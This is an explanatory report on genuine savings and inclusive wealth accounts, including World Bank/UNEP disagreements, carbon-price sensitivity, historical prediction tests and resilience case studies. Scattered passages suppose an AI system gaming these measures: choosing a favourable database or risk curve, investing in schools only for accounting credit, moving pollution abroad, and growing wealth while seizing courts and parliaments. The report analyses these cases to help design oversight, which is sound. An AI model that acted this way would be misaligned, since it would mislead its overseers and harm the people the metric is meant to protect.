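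McLaughlin and colleagues compared the World Bank's 2021 accounts with UNEP's 2018 accounts for the 128 countries that appear in both, from 1995 to 2014. In UNEP's accounts, Qatar's wealth per person fell by 4.72% a year, the worst record of any country, while in the World Bank's it grew by 3.51% a year. Qatar is a major gas exporter, so the difference in how the two bodies price fossil fuels probably explains part of the gap.

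The two accounts disagree about many countries, though Qatar is an extreme case. The World Bank found falling wealth per person in 17 countries and UNEP found it in 44. In 34 countries, the Bank found that wealth rose while UNEP found that it fell. Across all the countries, growth rates in one account explained only about 2% of the variation in the other, so they are almost useless for predicting each other.

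Suppose the operators of an AI system used both accounts as an alarm. If they ordered a review whenever either body reported a fall, they would have reviewed 51 of the 128 countries, compared with only about ten if they waited until both did. The first rule would mean many reviews of countries that may be doing well, and the second would miss any real decline that only one body detected. The accounts alone don't show which error would be more common, so the operators would need to compare past figures with what later happened to living standards.

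Both bodies have changed their methods since the editions that McLaughlin and colleagues compared. The World Bank's new index may have narrowed the gap for some resource exporters, but the global results still have opposite signs. The World Bank's publications also disagree on one of its main findings, the share of countries where GDP per person is rising while wealth per person falls. The 2024 report gives 15%, but the Bank's web page gives more than 25%.

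### Errors in ordinary saving figures

Some of the largest errors in genuine savings come from the conventional part of the calculation, not from the pricing of nature, which environmental economists have debated for decades. Gross saving is income minus consumption, so a small percentage error in either becomes a large percentage error in saving. If the example country had consumed 79 billion dollars instead of 78 billion, its genuine savings would be 2 billion instead of 3 billion. Understating consumption by just over 1% would therefore overstate genuine savings by 50%.

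A country's saving should also equal its domestic investment plus its current account balance, which is roughly what it earns from the rest of the world minus what it pays out. This gives statisticians another way to calculate genuine savings. McGrath and colleagues call the result "genuine investment", and in theory the two are identical.

One study tested how far the figures agree for 33 mostly rich countries, leaving out pollution. It calculated genuine savings twice for each country, taking the conventional data once from the World Bank and once from AMECO, a European Commission database. The results differed by an average of 0.92% of national income, more than twice the average adjustment for depletion of oil, minerals and timber, which was 0.4%. In seven countries, the choice of database changed whether genuine savings were positive or negative in at least one year. In Cyprus, the gap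 exceeded 20% of national income in one year.

McGrath and colleagues then compared savings with investment within each database. In the World Bank's data since 2000, the two differed by 0.8% of national income on average, and in six countries they had opposite signs in at least one year. For Iceland in 2012, genuine savings were −1.7% of national income and genuine investment was +2.3%. In AMECO the average difference was only 0.1%, which suggests careful bookkeeping can remove most of this error. But AMECO covers mainly high-income countries. Poorer countries more often have genuine savings close to zero, where a small error can change the sign, and their statistics are usually less reliable.

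McGrath and colleagues also cite Tokimatsu and Yasuoka (2025), who found large differences between the World Bank's wealth accounts and UNEP's. Their work shows that the World Bank's wealth accounts and its genuine savings figures can point in opposite directions for the same country.

McGrath and colleagues conclude that governments should stop treating zero as the line between sustainable and unsustainable, and look instead for savings that stay low for years. This is sensible advice for a finance ministry, but operators using the measure as an alarm on a powerful AI system would give the system several more years to act while they waited for repeated low readings. They could set the threshold well above zero and accept more false alarms, or use several databases and investigate whenever the results diverge. They would also have to decide in advance which database counts, because a system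 that could choose between two sources that differ by 1% of national income could improve its score without changing anything in the economy.

### The price of a ton of carbon

Pollution reduced the example country's savings by only 2 billion dollars, but that figure depends on an assumption about the future climate. Economists price carbon dioxide by its social cost, the damage that one more ton will do over all future years, discounted to the present.

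*Tracing sustainability in the long run* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Oxley, 2024) assembles genuine savings figures for 25 countries, some going back to 1850, and uses them to estimate a global total for the twentieth century. It calculates that total first with no charge for carbon, then with charges of 51, 131 and 1,455 dollars a ton, using lower prices for earlier years. The table gives the results and shows how each price would change the example country's genuine savings if it emitted 20 million tons a year and also caused 0.98 billion dollars of other pollution damage.

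| Carbon price | Where it comes from | The world's past growth | Example country's genuine savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | interim US government estimate | sustainable, with savings slightly lower than without a carbon charge | +$3.0 billion |
| $131 | a model in which governments limit warming to 2°C | sustainable, except during the Depression and the Second World War | +$1.4 billion |
| $1,455 | a model in which nobody controls emissions | unsustainable | −$25.1 billion |

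The two higher prices both come from a 2014 study by Pezzey and Burke. They differ because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and each ton does more damage the more carbon there already is. A ton emitted today will do moderate harm if governments control future emissions, and much more if they don't. So whether the past century's growth was sustainable depends on what governments do in the next century. McLaughlin and colleagues think recent climate events fit the higher price better.

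Even a single study can leave a wide range. Rennert and others (2022) estimated the social cost of carbon at 185 dollars a ton, with a range from 44 to 413. In the example country, genuine savings would be about 3.1 billion dollars at the low end of that range and −4.2 billion at the high end.

The value of technical progress is similarly uncertain, but including it usually raises the result. McLaughlin and colleagues found that most spells of negative genuine savings disappeared once they added the present value of future productivity growth. For Argentina, this added 8.5% of GDP if they counted the next 10 years of growth, 10.1% for 20 years and 15.9% for 30. The 7.4-point gap between the 10-year and 30-year figures is almost as large as average genuine savings across their database, which were 7.8% of GDP without this addition.

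The accounts also differ in which country they charge for carbon emissions. Genuine savings deducts the cost from the country that emits the carbon. UNEP makes a separate adjustment for damage in the countries that suffer it, and found some of the largest effects in Mali, Rwanda and Ethiopia, which emit very little. The World Bank's wealth totals include climate damage only if it lowers the value of some other asset, such as farmland. If an AI system ran a coal-burning economy, its emissions would lower its score under genuine savings, but under UNEP's method most of the damage could be counted in other countries' accounts.

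A government that used genuine savings as a target would have to fix the carbon price in advance, and its choice could decide the result. Operators who used genuine savings as a check could calculate it at several carbon prices and look more closely at any plan that passes at 51 dollars and fails at 413. This would show them which plans' results depend on the carbon price, though not which price is right.

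### Old figures and new rules

UNEP's latest wealth figures are for 2019 and the World Bank's are for 2020, so by the end of 2026 they were seven and six years old. UNEP describes its report as biennial, but editions have come out in 2012, 2014, 2018 and 2023. The World Bank still lists the 2024 edition as its latest and last updated the data files in January 2025. McGrath and colleagues found somewhat more recent World Bank figures for genuine savings, up to 2021. The UK's statistics office has published its own inclusive wealth accounts up to 2022.

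None of these accounts covers a year in which AI agents did much of the world's work. If such agents began to run down a country's wealth today, the published figures might not show it until the 2030s. National statisticians could calculate genuine savings sooner, because it requires little more than the ordinary accounts and data on resources, pollution and schools. The World Bank has released its code and most of its input data, so outsiders can update the estimates or test other assumptions without asking anyone who might have an interest in the result.

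The rules for the ordinary accounts are also changing. In 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new version of the global standard, the System of National Accounts, which treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, like wear on machines. GDP stays the same because it is calculated before subtracting these costs, but net income falls. The example country's net income drops from 100 − 12 = 88 billion dollars under the old rules to 100 − 12 − 9 = 79 billion under the new ones.

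The 2025 standard also adds renewable energy resources to the list of assets. It recommends human capital accounts as an extension to the core accounts, with lifetime earnings as one of the recommended methods. These changes should make national figures easier to compare, and the new treatment of depletion puts part of the genuine savings formula into the official accounts. But human capital remains outside the core accounts, and countries can still choose between methods. McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley had called for a single standard for total wealth, as there is for GDP, but the new rules don't provide one.

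Many countries will also struggle to apply the rules. In a 2023 United Nations survey, 90 countries reported producing some environmental accounts, but most of these recorded only physical quantities. Just 22 countries had put a monetary value on their timber, and 15 on their water. Anyone who wants an up-to-date figure for natural capital in most of the world will have to estimate much of it from satellite images, market prices and other countries' data.

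## Historical tests: whether genuine savings predicted later living standards

Published genuine savings may predict poorly because the accounts contain so many errors and rough prices. Researchers have tested this by calculating genuine savings for past years and comparing them with consumption in the following decades. Higher savings were usually followed by larger gains in consumption, but the gains were often larger or smaller than the theory predicts. For rich countries, the results depend heavily on how researchers treat technical progress.

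### How the tests work

In theory, a country's genuine savings this year equal the present value of all later changes in its consumption. Suppose they were $500 per person in 1980. A researcher can test the theory by discounting each year's change in consumption per person from 1981 to 2000 back to 1980 and adding up the results. If the theory holds and the accounts are complete, the total should be close to $500.

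A war or an oil discovery can throw off the result for any one country, so researchers repeat the calculation for many countries or many starting years and fit a straight line:

present value of later consumption changes = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × genuine savings + error

The theory predicts an intercept, *β*₀, of 0 and a slope, *β*₁, of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that each extra dollar of genuine savings was associated with only 50 cents of later gains. An intercept of $300 would mean that countries with no genuine savings still gained $300 per person, presumably because of something missing from the accounts. Researchers also test weaker predictions, such as a slope of 1 with any intercept, or a slope above 0.

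The theory covers all future time, but a test can cover only a fixed number of years. For example, a household that overspends might not have to cut back until its money runs out after 28 years. Its consumption would not change during a 20-year test, so its negative genuine savings would look like a false alarm. A 30-year test would include the collapse.

### Poor and rich countries since 1970

Ferreira and Vincent (2005) ran the first such test in *Genuine Savings*, using World Bank data from 1970 onwards. Of the 136 countries in the database, only 93 had enough data for a 10-year horizon and 83 for a 20-year one. Ferreira and Vincent compared each country's current consumption with its average consumption over the following years. They calculated genuine savings by subtracting depreciation and then resource depletion from gross investment, and then adding education spending.

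All four measures failed the strict test. The slope rose as the measure became more complete, but adding education lowered it. Oxley and colleagues reported a negative slope for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the members that saved more tended to see smaller gains later.

*Genuine Savings* also reports that a simple time-series model, which forecasts a series from its own past, predicted consumption better than any of the four measures. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to give warning, since extending a trend doesn't require putting a price on forests or other natural resources. But extending a trend works best when nothing changes. If a country is living off an oil field that will run dry in ten years, a forecast based on past consumption would miss the coming fall, while genuine savings might reveal it. Average accuracy over many ordinary years doesn't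 show how well a measure would do in such a case.

The World Bank ran its own test for its 2006 report *Where Is the Wealth of Nations?* It took savings in each year from 1976 to 1980 and followed consumption per person for the next 20 years, in 55 to 79 countries. The slopes for genuine savings ranged from 0.78 to 1.28, and none differed significantly from 1. But the 1980 slope of 0.99 had a margin of error of about 0.4, so the true value could plausibly be 0.6 or 1.4. The five results also aren't independent, because even the first and last 20-year periods share 16 years. Gross saving, which ignores both depreciation and depletion, passed the same test, although it explained less of the variation between countries in four of the five years.

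The World Bank also counted how often each measure gave the wrong signal. On average, consumption later fell in 22% of the countries with positive genuine savings and rose in 38% of those with negative genuine savings. A fall here means the later changes in consumption had a negative present value. The Bank's ratios for 1980 imply the following results for 79 countries, 24 of which later had a fall.

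| Measure in 1980 | Countries with a negative figure | Correct warnings | False alarms | Falls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Net saving (after depreciation) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| Genuine savings | 27 | 16 | 11 | 8 |

A country with negative genuine savings had a 59% chance of a later fall, compared with 15% for a country with positive genuine savings, so the measure is useful but far from a reliable forecast. Moving from net saving to genuine savings, mainly by subtracting resource depletion, gave six more correct warnings and nine more false alarms. The Bank thought its method probably overstated depletion in countries with large mineral deposits, which may explain some of the false alarms. Nine more false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for six more correct warnings if an alarm only leads to a human review, but may not be if it shuts down an AI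 system that runs a power grid.

The Bank tested a version of its published genuine savings measure that left out education spending, which had performed "exceedingly badly" in earlier tests, and carbon damage, most of which occurs later or in other countries. Even this version had no significant relationship with later consumption in high-income countries.

In *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption* (2008), Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent compared savings in 64 developing countries between 1970 and 1982 with changes in consumption over the following 20 years. The slope relating the two was reliably positive only for savings measures that subtracted resource depletion, and even then it was significantly below 1. They concluded that published savings figures can serve as signals of future consumption only if they account for depletion. This is stronger evidence for counting natural capital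 than the World Bank's test, because gross saving also passed that test.

The World Bank has revised its data several times since these studies. *Resource Rents, Genuine Savings and Sustainable Development* (2024) repeated the 2005 and 2008 tests with the revised figures and found that little had changed. In the sample from 2005, genuine savings fitted the theory somewhat better over 20 years but were still far from the predicted slope of 1. In the sample of 64 developing countries, the fit for the more complete measures mostly got worse. Results for poorer countries improved once the data ran to 2021 and included more of them. For countries outside the OECD, and for sub-Saharan Africa over 20 years, the study could not reject a slope of 1. The paper cautions against making too much of the African result because economic statistics there are generally poor. Poor data can also make a measure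 more likely to pass the test, because a wider margin of error makes a slope of 1 harder to rule out.

The same study suggests several reasons why savings might not lead to the predicted gains. Owners may move money abroad without it being recorded, and governments may choose investments for political reasons and earn little from them. In rich countries, growth may depend more on technical progress, or people may already consume so much that they use extra wealth in other ways.

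Faulty savings figures could also produce a low slope. McGrath and colleagues compared two databases for 12 countries and found that genuine savings differed by an average of 1.5% of national income before 1995, and by 3.4% in Italy. The cross-country tests rely heavily on data from those years. In a simple regression, random errors in the savings figures pull the slope towards zero. If half the recorded variation in savings were error, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.5. The theory could therefore be right even where the published figures predict badly, but this wouldn't help an operator who has only those figures.

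### Britain from 1765

In *Testing Genuine Savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being*, Greasley, Hanley and colleagues (2014) used British data going back to 1765 to test whether genuine savings predicted living standards up to 100 years later. Annual consumption figures start only in 1870, so they also measured living standards by real wages (wages adjusted for inflation).

For consumption over 100 years, at a discount rate of 2.5%, the slope was 0.40 for produced capital alone. Subtracting resource depletion raised it to 0.68, and adding education raised it to 1.04. In theory, a more complete measure should give a slope closer to 1, as it did here. For real wages, however, the slope was 2.71, so wage gains were nearly three times as large as predicted. Raising the discount rate by one percentage point, to 3.5%, made the wage result consistent with a slope of 1.

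Long records also create a statistical problem, because any two series that grow over time will seem related, even British consumption and the height of an oak tree. Economists therefore look for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between two drifting series. If genuine savings and later consumption gains are cointegrated, the gap between the actual gains and those predicted by the line may widen for a few years but doesn't drift indefinitely. Cointegration makes it less likely that the slope is a coincidence, although it doesn't prove that saving caused the gains. Greasley and colleagues found cointegration between genuine savings and consumption gains over 20 years, but not over 100 years, where the slope was closest to 1.

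When economists subtract wealth dilution, the effect of spreading wealth over a growing population, Britain's genuine savings are negative throughout the nineteenth century and persistently positive only in the 1960s. Yet British living standards were much higher in 1900 than in 1800, so a check based on the corrected figure would have warned of decline throughout a century of industrial growth. Greasley and colleagues caution that this correction is uncertain because they had to estimate total wealth from consumption.

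The correction did little better elsewhere. In the World Bank's test, it lowered the slopes to between 0.36 and 0.78. By the Bank's ratios, wealth per person was falling in 35 of 58 countries in 1980, and consumption later rose in 21 of those 35. In the 2008 study of developing countries, the correction made no significant difference. The World Bank's current accounts of wealth per person differ from these early estimates and include human capital, but they start too late for anyone to test them over 50 years.

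### Three countries over 50 years

Oxley and colleagues tested Britain, the United States and Germany from 1870. They measured living standards by consumption per person and used each country's average real interest rate as its discount rate. They calculated genuine savings twice, first in the usual way and then with the present value of the next 20 years of productivity growth added. The table gives the slopes for both versions.

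| Country and measure | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, genuine savings | 1.22 | 1.55 | 0.39 |
| Britain, with productivity | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| United States, genuine savings | 0.93 | 1.01 | −0.06 |
| United States, with productivity | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| Germany, genuine savings | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Germany, with productivity | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.39 |

Ordinary genuine savings predicted fairly well over 20 and 30 years. The American slopes of 0.93 and 1.01 are close to what the theory predicts, but the 20-year line has an intercept of about $1,000 per person, at 1990 prices. Consumption would therefore have grown substantially even in years with no genuine savings.

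Over 50 years, the American slope was −0.06, so savings had no apparent relationship with later gains. American genuine savings per person peaked around 1907, then fell until the Depression and the Second World War, and didn't pass the old peak until the mid-1960s. Over the same period, the value of future consumption gains kept rising. Genuine savings in the 1930s would have given an American official good reason to expect, wrongly, that the country would become poorer.

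Oxley and colleagues attribute the difference to technical progress. Once they added productivity growth to the measure, the American 50-year slope rose to 1.07 and the intercept was close to zero, so the result passed even the strict test. But the same adjustment worsened the 20-year results, reducing the slopes in all three countries to about half of what the theory predicts.

The evidence for a stable long-run relationship, or cointegration, is also mixed. Before any adjustment for unusual years, only the British figures that included productivity showed cointegration. The American ones showed it after Oxley and colleagues added a term for 1931–40 to the regression. Adding a similar term for 1944–48 to the German regression produced cointegration over 50 years but raised the slope from 1.39 to 1.88, perhaps because the accounts omit Germany's new post-war institutions.

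A measure used as an alarm has to work during periods like the Depression. A historian can reasonably treat those years as a special case, but someone watching the measure in 1931 could not have known which years to set aside, or that the old relationship would return.

The German result also depends on the discount rate. Oxley and colleagues used 1.95%, and they report that a related study using 3% found a 50-year slope of 1.01. The discount rate may therefore explain much of Germany's unexpectedly fast growth, and Oxley and colleagues could not tell how much of it was due to missing capital.

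### A forecast inside the measure

In the three-country study, the productivity adjustment averaged 19% of GDP in Britain, 26% in the United States and 34% in Germany. Ordinary genuine savings average only 7.8% of GDP in the historical database of McLaughlin and colleagues. In most years, then, more of the adjusted figure comes from expected productivity growth than from forests, factories and schools.

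To calculate the adjustment, economists estimate how much growth in total factor productivity will add to GDP over the next 20 or 30 years and discount the result to the present. Greasley and colleagues estimated the adjustment for Britain at about 2% of GDP in the late eighteenth century and 21% in the late twentieth, using a 20-year horizon and a 2.5% discount rate.

These historical calculations use information that nobody had at the time. The British figure for 1900 includes productivity growth from the years after 1900, which Greasley and colleagues could estimate from later records but a statistician in 1900 would have had to guess. They then used this figure to predict consumption after 1900. Because higher productivity is one of the main reasons consumption grows, the test partly uses later growth to predict later growth. The good 50-year results show that productivity matters for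 long-run living standards, but not that anyone could have forecast it well enough to make the measure work.

The result also depends on how many years of future productivity growth are counted. Oxley and colleagues reported that the British 50-year slope differed significantly from 1 when they counted 20 years, but was consistent with 1 when they counted 30. If spending on schools makes workers more productive, the accounts may also count the benefit twice, once as education and again as productivity. Greasley and colleagues checked for this by leaving education out, and the slopes over 100 years barely changed.

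The size of the productivity adjustment is a more serious problem for an alarm. With productivity included, Britain and the United States had no negative years after 1870, even during the Depression and the world wars, so an alarm set at zero would never have gone off. Suppose a country's ordinary genuine savings are −5% of GDP and the productivity forecast adds 20%, for a total of +15%. The true total would fall to zero only if the forecast were four times too high.

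The American record shows that leaving productivity out of genuine savings causes false alarms. A practical solution is to publish two separate figures, one that includes expected productivity growth and one that doesn't. If the second is negative, operators could ask how much productivity growth the country needs to make up the loss, and whether there is good evidence for expecting it. This would be especially important with a powerful AI system in the economy, since a forecast that AI will double productivity growth would roughly double the productivity adjustment and could hide very large losses of other assets.

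### Chile, Venezuela and other national records

Britain, the United States and Germany had few years of negative genuine savings, most of them during wars or the Depression, so they offer little evidence about long declines. McLaughlin and colleagues studied a wider range of countries, with some records starting in 1850. Most of these countries had only short negative spells and then recovered.

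The exceptions were Chile and Venezuela, which relied heavily on extracting natural resources and had negative genuine savings over several consecutive periods. In Chile, average genuine savings per person were negative between 1950 and 1990 because the country did not reinvest its copper earnings in other capital. Australia also had a large mining industry but kept its genuine savings positive by reinvesting the proceeds.

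Of the two countries with persistently negative genuine savings, Venezuela eventually suffered an economic collapse, while Chile is now among the richest countries in South America. Chile might have been richer still if it had invested more of its copper income, though there is no way to tell from the historical record. But decades of negative genuine savings evidently don't always lead to economic collapse, and two countries are too few to estimate how often they do.

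Across the whole database, countries with higher genuine savings tended to have faster GDP growth in three of the four periods that McLaughlin and colleagues examined, but this relationship did not hold between 1914 and 1945. These comparisons use savings and growth from the same period, so they are weaker evidence of prediction than the tests of later consumption.

Results from other countries are also mixed. McLaughlin and colleagues report that studies of Australia and Ireland support the British findings, including a 2024 study of Ireland that added measures of technical change. Lindmark and others (2018) found that Sweden did not fit those findings between 1850 and 2000. Sweden grew rich over that time, so poverty or economic collapse can't explain the mismatch. New Zealand's record in the database, from 1950 to 2000, has no negative years, so it can't show whether a negative figure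 would have been a useful warning.

### What past data cannot settle

Researchers disagree about how to read this record. McGrath and colleagues say that a substantial body of work supports genuine savings as a predictor of long-term well-being. *Resource Rents, Genuine Savings and Sustainable Development* concludes that the World Bank's figures still fail to predict consumption accurately. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability*, a review of the field, calls the measure's performance "varying". Much of the disagreement comes from which studies researchers rely on. The long national studies support the measure if one accepts the productivity adjustment, while the cross-country studies mostly leave the adjustment out and find a weaker relationship.

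The long studies contain less evidence than their length suggests because their test periods overlap. Oxley and colleagues used 91 starting years for their 50-year tests, but periods that start a year apart share 49 of their 50 years. Only two full 50-year periods fit between 1870 and 2008 without overlapping, so three countries provide only six such periods, all affected by the same world wars.

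The countries with the best historical records tend to be those that prospered. A government that collapses is less likely to leave two centuries of investment and wage data, and historians have done the most work on a few successful economies. In Britain, the United States and Germany, people were richer at the end of every 50-year period since 1870 than at the start. The tests can show whether larger savings went with larger gains, but they provide very little evidence about how the measure behaves before a lasting decline, let alone before a collapse that ends the record.

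Consumption is also only a proxy for well-being. In the British data, the same savings figures predicted consumption fairly well over 100 years but real wages badly, partly because the two tests cover different periods and perhaps because workers' share of income rose. McLaughlin and colleagues compared genuine savings per person with a version of the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health, and found a weak relationship that grew stronger over time. But rich countries tend to have both more to save and higher development scores, so this relationship is little evidence that savings predict later improvements.

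None of the tests measured whether people kept control of their institutions. If an AI system made everyone richer over 50 years while taking over courts and parliaments, the tests would count that as a success for genuine savings.

The tests also use data from a time when nobody had a reason to manipulate genuine savings. The savings figures in the early cross-country tests come mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, before the measure existed, and historians calculated the British figures for 1765 more than two centuries later. Governments and businesses built railways, opened mines and paid teachers for reasons unrelated to the measure, so the observed relationship between savings and later consumption depends on what people invested in when no one was rewarding them for a higher score.

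An AI system rewarded for raising genuine savings would choose investments differently than people did in the past. Some past spending on schools was wasted, but it also paid for a lot of teaching that parents and governments wanted. If a system spent money on schools only because the accounts record it as investment, the share that produced any learning could be much lower, and the slopes estimated from past data would no longer apply.

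## Case studies: what the wealth accounts leave out

Economists have known for decades that wealth accounts leave out important things, and have proposed ways to include them. Some of these proposals work reasonably well for a farming district with monthly groundwater readings, but they are much harder to apply to a whole civilization.

### Groundwater in the Goulburn-Broken catchment

The Goulburn-Broken catchment in south-eastern Australia is one of the country's most important farming regions. Farmers cleared the trees that used to draw up rainwater and then irrigated the land, so the water table rose. Crops grow normally while the groundwater stays more than about two metres below the surface. If it rises above that level, it carries dissolved salt into the topsoil, and the damage can last for decades. After heavy crop losses in the wet years of the 1950s and early 1970s, the region installed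 about 500 pumps to keep the water down.

A field with groundwater 3 metres down yields as much as one with groundwater 20 metres down. An account based on current production would therefore value them equally, even though a few wet years could ruin the first. *A resilience perspective of the SEEA*, a study of the United Nations' system of environmental accounts, warns that accounts of this kind overvalue assets that are close to collapse.

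Economists account for resilience by treating it as an asset with its own shadow price. Mäler and Li (2010), in *Measuring sustainability under regime shift uncertainty*, define resilience as the largest disturbance a system can absorb without flipping into a qualitatively different state. An extra unit of resilience makes a flip less likely in every future period, and its shadow price is the present value of the losses it is expected to prevent.

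Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating Resilience in the Assessment of Inclusive Wealth*, had already tried an early version of this method in the catchment, with Mäler and Li on the team. They measured resilience as the distance, *X*, between the water table and the two-metre threshold. In 1991 the water was 3 metres down, so *X* was 1 metre. Using monthly readings from one central site since 1974, they estimated the chance of a flip in any month as:

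chance of a flip = 0.4583 × e^(−2.75*X*)

This gives 2.9% a month at a distance of 1 metre and 0.7% at 1.5 metres. They assumed that a flip would destroy 90% of the value of the vulnerable dairy land and 99% of that of the vulnerable orchards, about 91 million Australian dollars in all. With a 4% discount rate and a 40-year horizon, each extra ten centimetres of distance was worth $4.6 million if normal rainfall returned, or $5.7 million if the drought at the time continued.

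Between 1991 and 2001 the drought lowered the water table by half a metre. With every other asset held constant, the ordinary accounts would show no change in wealth. Including resilience adds $22.9 million under the normal forecast and $28.6 million under the dry one. Walker and colleagues put these gains at 7.0% and 8.4% of the region's wealth, but in calculating that wealth, they multiplied the price of orchard land by the much larger area of dairy land. With the areas they list, the gains are about 13% and 16%. The study also treats a drought as a gain in wealth, because it ignores the direct harm that dry weather does to crops.

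The price depends heavily on the shape of the risk curve. Walker and colleagues tried three curves that all give a 2.9% monthly risk at a distance of 1 metre, and under normal rainfall the price of ten centimetres ranged from $1.8 million to $4.6 million. A $30 million scheme to lower the water table by a metre would look worthwhile at the highest price but not at the lowest. The region got through 1991–2001 without a flip, but under their main curve the chance of that was only about 15%, so the curve may overstate the danger. Walker and colleagues write that the results "cannot be used in any real world sense".

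Even this rough estimate required a known threshold, a single variable that measured the distance to it, decades of readings, land values on both sides of the threshold and a rainfall forecast. The same catchment has at least two other possible thresholds. Wildlife declines steeply once native vegetation covers less than about 30% of the land, and the irrigation canals may become too expensive to repair. Walker and colleagues did not try to price the combined risk.

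For a civilization, most of this information is missing. *The economics of resilience* (Li, Crépin and Folke, 2018) reviews models in which managers don't know where a threshold lies but can learn. That may help with lakes and fisheries, where managers can compare many similar cases. For the world's food or financial system, it isn't even clear which variable would measure the distance to collapse, so a price would be largely guesswork.

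Setting a limit requires less information than setting a price. The catchment's managers could forbid any plan that brings the water within 2.5 metres of the surface without knowing what ten centimetres of depth are worth. An AI system rewarded for raising total wealth would need that price, and could gain a great deal from a favourable choice of curve.

### How far other capital can replace nature

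Weak sustainability allows a country to run down its natural capital if it builds up enough of other kinds of capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For machines and energy, it is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of machines relative to energy when energy becomes 1% more expensive.

Suppose output depends equally on machines, *M*, and nature, *N*, and both start at 1. If half of nature is lost and the elasticity of substitution is 2, then 67% more machines will restore output. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is 2/(1/*M* + 1/*N*). With *N* at 0.5, output stays below its old level of 1 however many machines the country builds. A planner who assumed an elasticity of 2 when it was actually 0.5 would approve trading nature for machines that could never make up for the loss.

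Most of the evidence concerns energy, because the 1973 oil crisis made economists ask whether industry could manage with less of it. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, describe an earlier review that found capital and energy to be substitutes in 144 of 148 estimates. Markandya and Pedroso-Galinato, in *How Substitutable Is Natural Capital?*, used data from 67 countries to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.14 between land and a combination of produced and human capital. These results make weak sustainability look plausible.

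Cohen and colleagues found nine kinds of statistical problem in this research. For example, national data can't show whether a country's steelworks are using less energy per ton or making less steel. Comparisons between countries may attribute the effects of regulation to prices, and many of the studies use data from before 1973. Cohen and colleagues considered only two studies reasonably reliable. One compares clean and dirty energy, so it doesn't show whether anything else can replace energy. The other covers Canadian cement and metal producers, and its elasticities between capital and energy range from 0.13 to 0.69, including margins of error.

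The evidence on substitution is weakest for the natural assets that matter most. Companies pay little or nothing to use the atmosphere, the oceans or biodiversity, so they rarely have to cope with a shortage, and economists can't observe how companies would respond to one. Past substitution is also a poor guide near a tipping point, where a small further loss can have very large effects.

Cohen and colleagues therefore turned to engineering and farming studies. Industry has been cutting the energy it uses per unit of output by 1% to 1.5% a year, yet its total energy use rose by 79% between 1973 and 2014 because demand grew faster. World food production may have to nearly double by 2050, but farms in the United States, western Europe and parts of Asia and Latin America have already made most of the easy improvements in yield. Cohen and colleagues conclude that substitutability is probably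 low to moderate. New technology doesn't always raise it. Batteries, for example, create a new dependence on lithium.

Economists can reply that a correct price would rise as nature became scarce. *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* shows how much this rise depends on the elasticity of substitution between ecosystem services and other goods. In its model, if a forest's services stay constant, their value grows at the rate of consumption growth divided by this elasticity. If consumption grows by 2% a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the value of those services grows by about 4% a year, so in a century they are worth 50 times as much as today. With an elasticity of 2, they are worth less than three times as much. The forest's price today therefore depends mostly on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

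### Germany after 1945

The wealth accounts don't list institutions as an asset. Oxley and colleagues suggest this omission may explain why German consumption grew faster after the war than predicted from savings and expected productivity growth.

West Germany replaced a dictatorship with an elected government in 1949, received Marshall Aid and joined its neighbours in the European Coal and Steel Community. In the East, the Soviet occupiers stripped factories of their equipment. Some economic historians think the Marshall Plan also helped create a social contract in the West that favoured growth. A wealth account that included the bombed factories but not the new constitution would have understated West Germany's wealth.

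The choice of discount rate may explain much of the gap instead. A related study that used a 3% rate and adjusted for the war found a slope of 1.18 rather than 1.88, which leaves only a small part of the unexpected growth to be explained by better institutions.

Oxley and colleagues accept in principle that the accounts already include institutions through total factor productivity, since people produce more with the same machines when courts are honest and contracts hold. But they note that nobody knows how long the benefits last or how to discount them. Productivity also combines the effects of institutions with those of inventions. If an AI system weakened a country's courts while introducing much better machines, productivity could still rise. Operators who wanted to protect the courts would need a separate measure, such as how often the government obeys rulings against it.

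### Losers inside and outside the country

Suppose a dam costs 900 villagers $2,000 each and brings 100 landowners $30,000 each. Total wealth rises by $1.2 million and average wealth by $1,200, although nine out of ten people are poorer.

Economists can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. If the villagers own $10,000 each and the landowners $1 million each, and a dollar's weight is inversely proportional to its owner's wealth, the villagers' loss counts 60 times as much as the landowners' gain. But someone has to choose the weights, and many applied researchers avoid the question. Walker and colleagues, for instance, assumed that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone.

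Environmental damage also often hurts poor people more than others. According to Oxley and colleagues, this was one of four reasons the economist David Pearce and his co-authors gave in 1989 for protecting natural capital itself, as strong sustainability requires. The others were that substitutes may be inadequate, that some losses are irreversible and that the future is uncertain.

National accounts can also miss losses abroad. In the Goulburn-Broken study, enough extra pumping to lower the water table by a metre would add about $46 million to the region's wealth under the normal forecast. That figure leaves out the loss to people downstream, because the pumps discharge salty water into the Murray River. A physical cap on how much salt the region may release protects those people. Once the region reaches the cap, it has to pump the water into evaporation basins instead.

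Companies sometimes move pollution to another country. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that some German chemical producers did this. They also cite a study that attributed 8.6% of the growth of American companies' foreign subsidiaries to weaker environmental rules in the host countries. An AI system rewarded for raising one country's wealth would also have an incentive to move pollution abroad. Its operators could reward it for raising global wealth instead, but a global total makes it even easier for large gains in one place to hide losses in another.

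### Why extinction risk barely affects prices

An asset that yields 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.04 = 25 at a discount rate of 4%. If humanity also has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the asset is worth 1/0.041 = 24.4. The risk lowers its price by only 2.4%, although it implies almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century. It also lowers the prices of other long-lived assets by a similar proportion, so it has little effect on whether a planner chooses forests or factories. If the risk stays constant, it also doesn't make wealth fall from year to year.

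The risk reduces the asset's value far more at a lower discount rate. At 0.1%, the same asset would be worth 1,000 without the risk and 500 with it.

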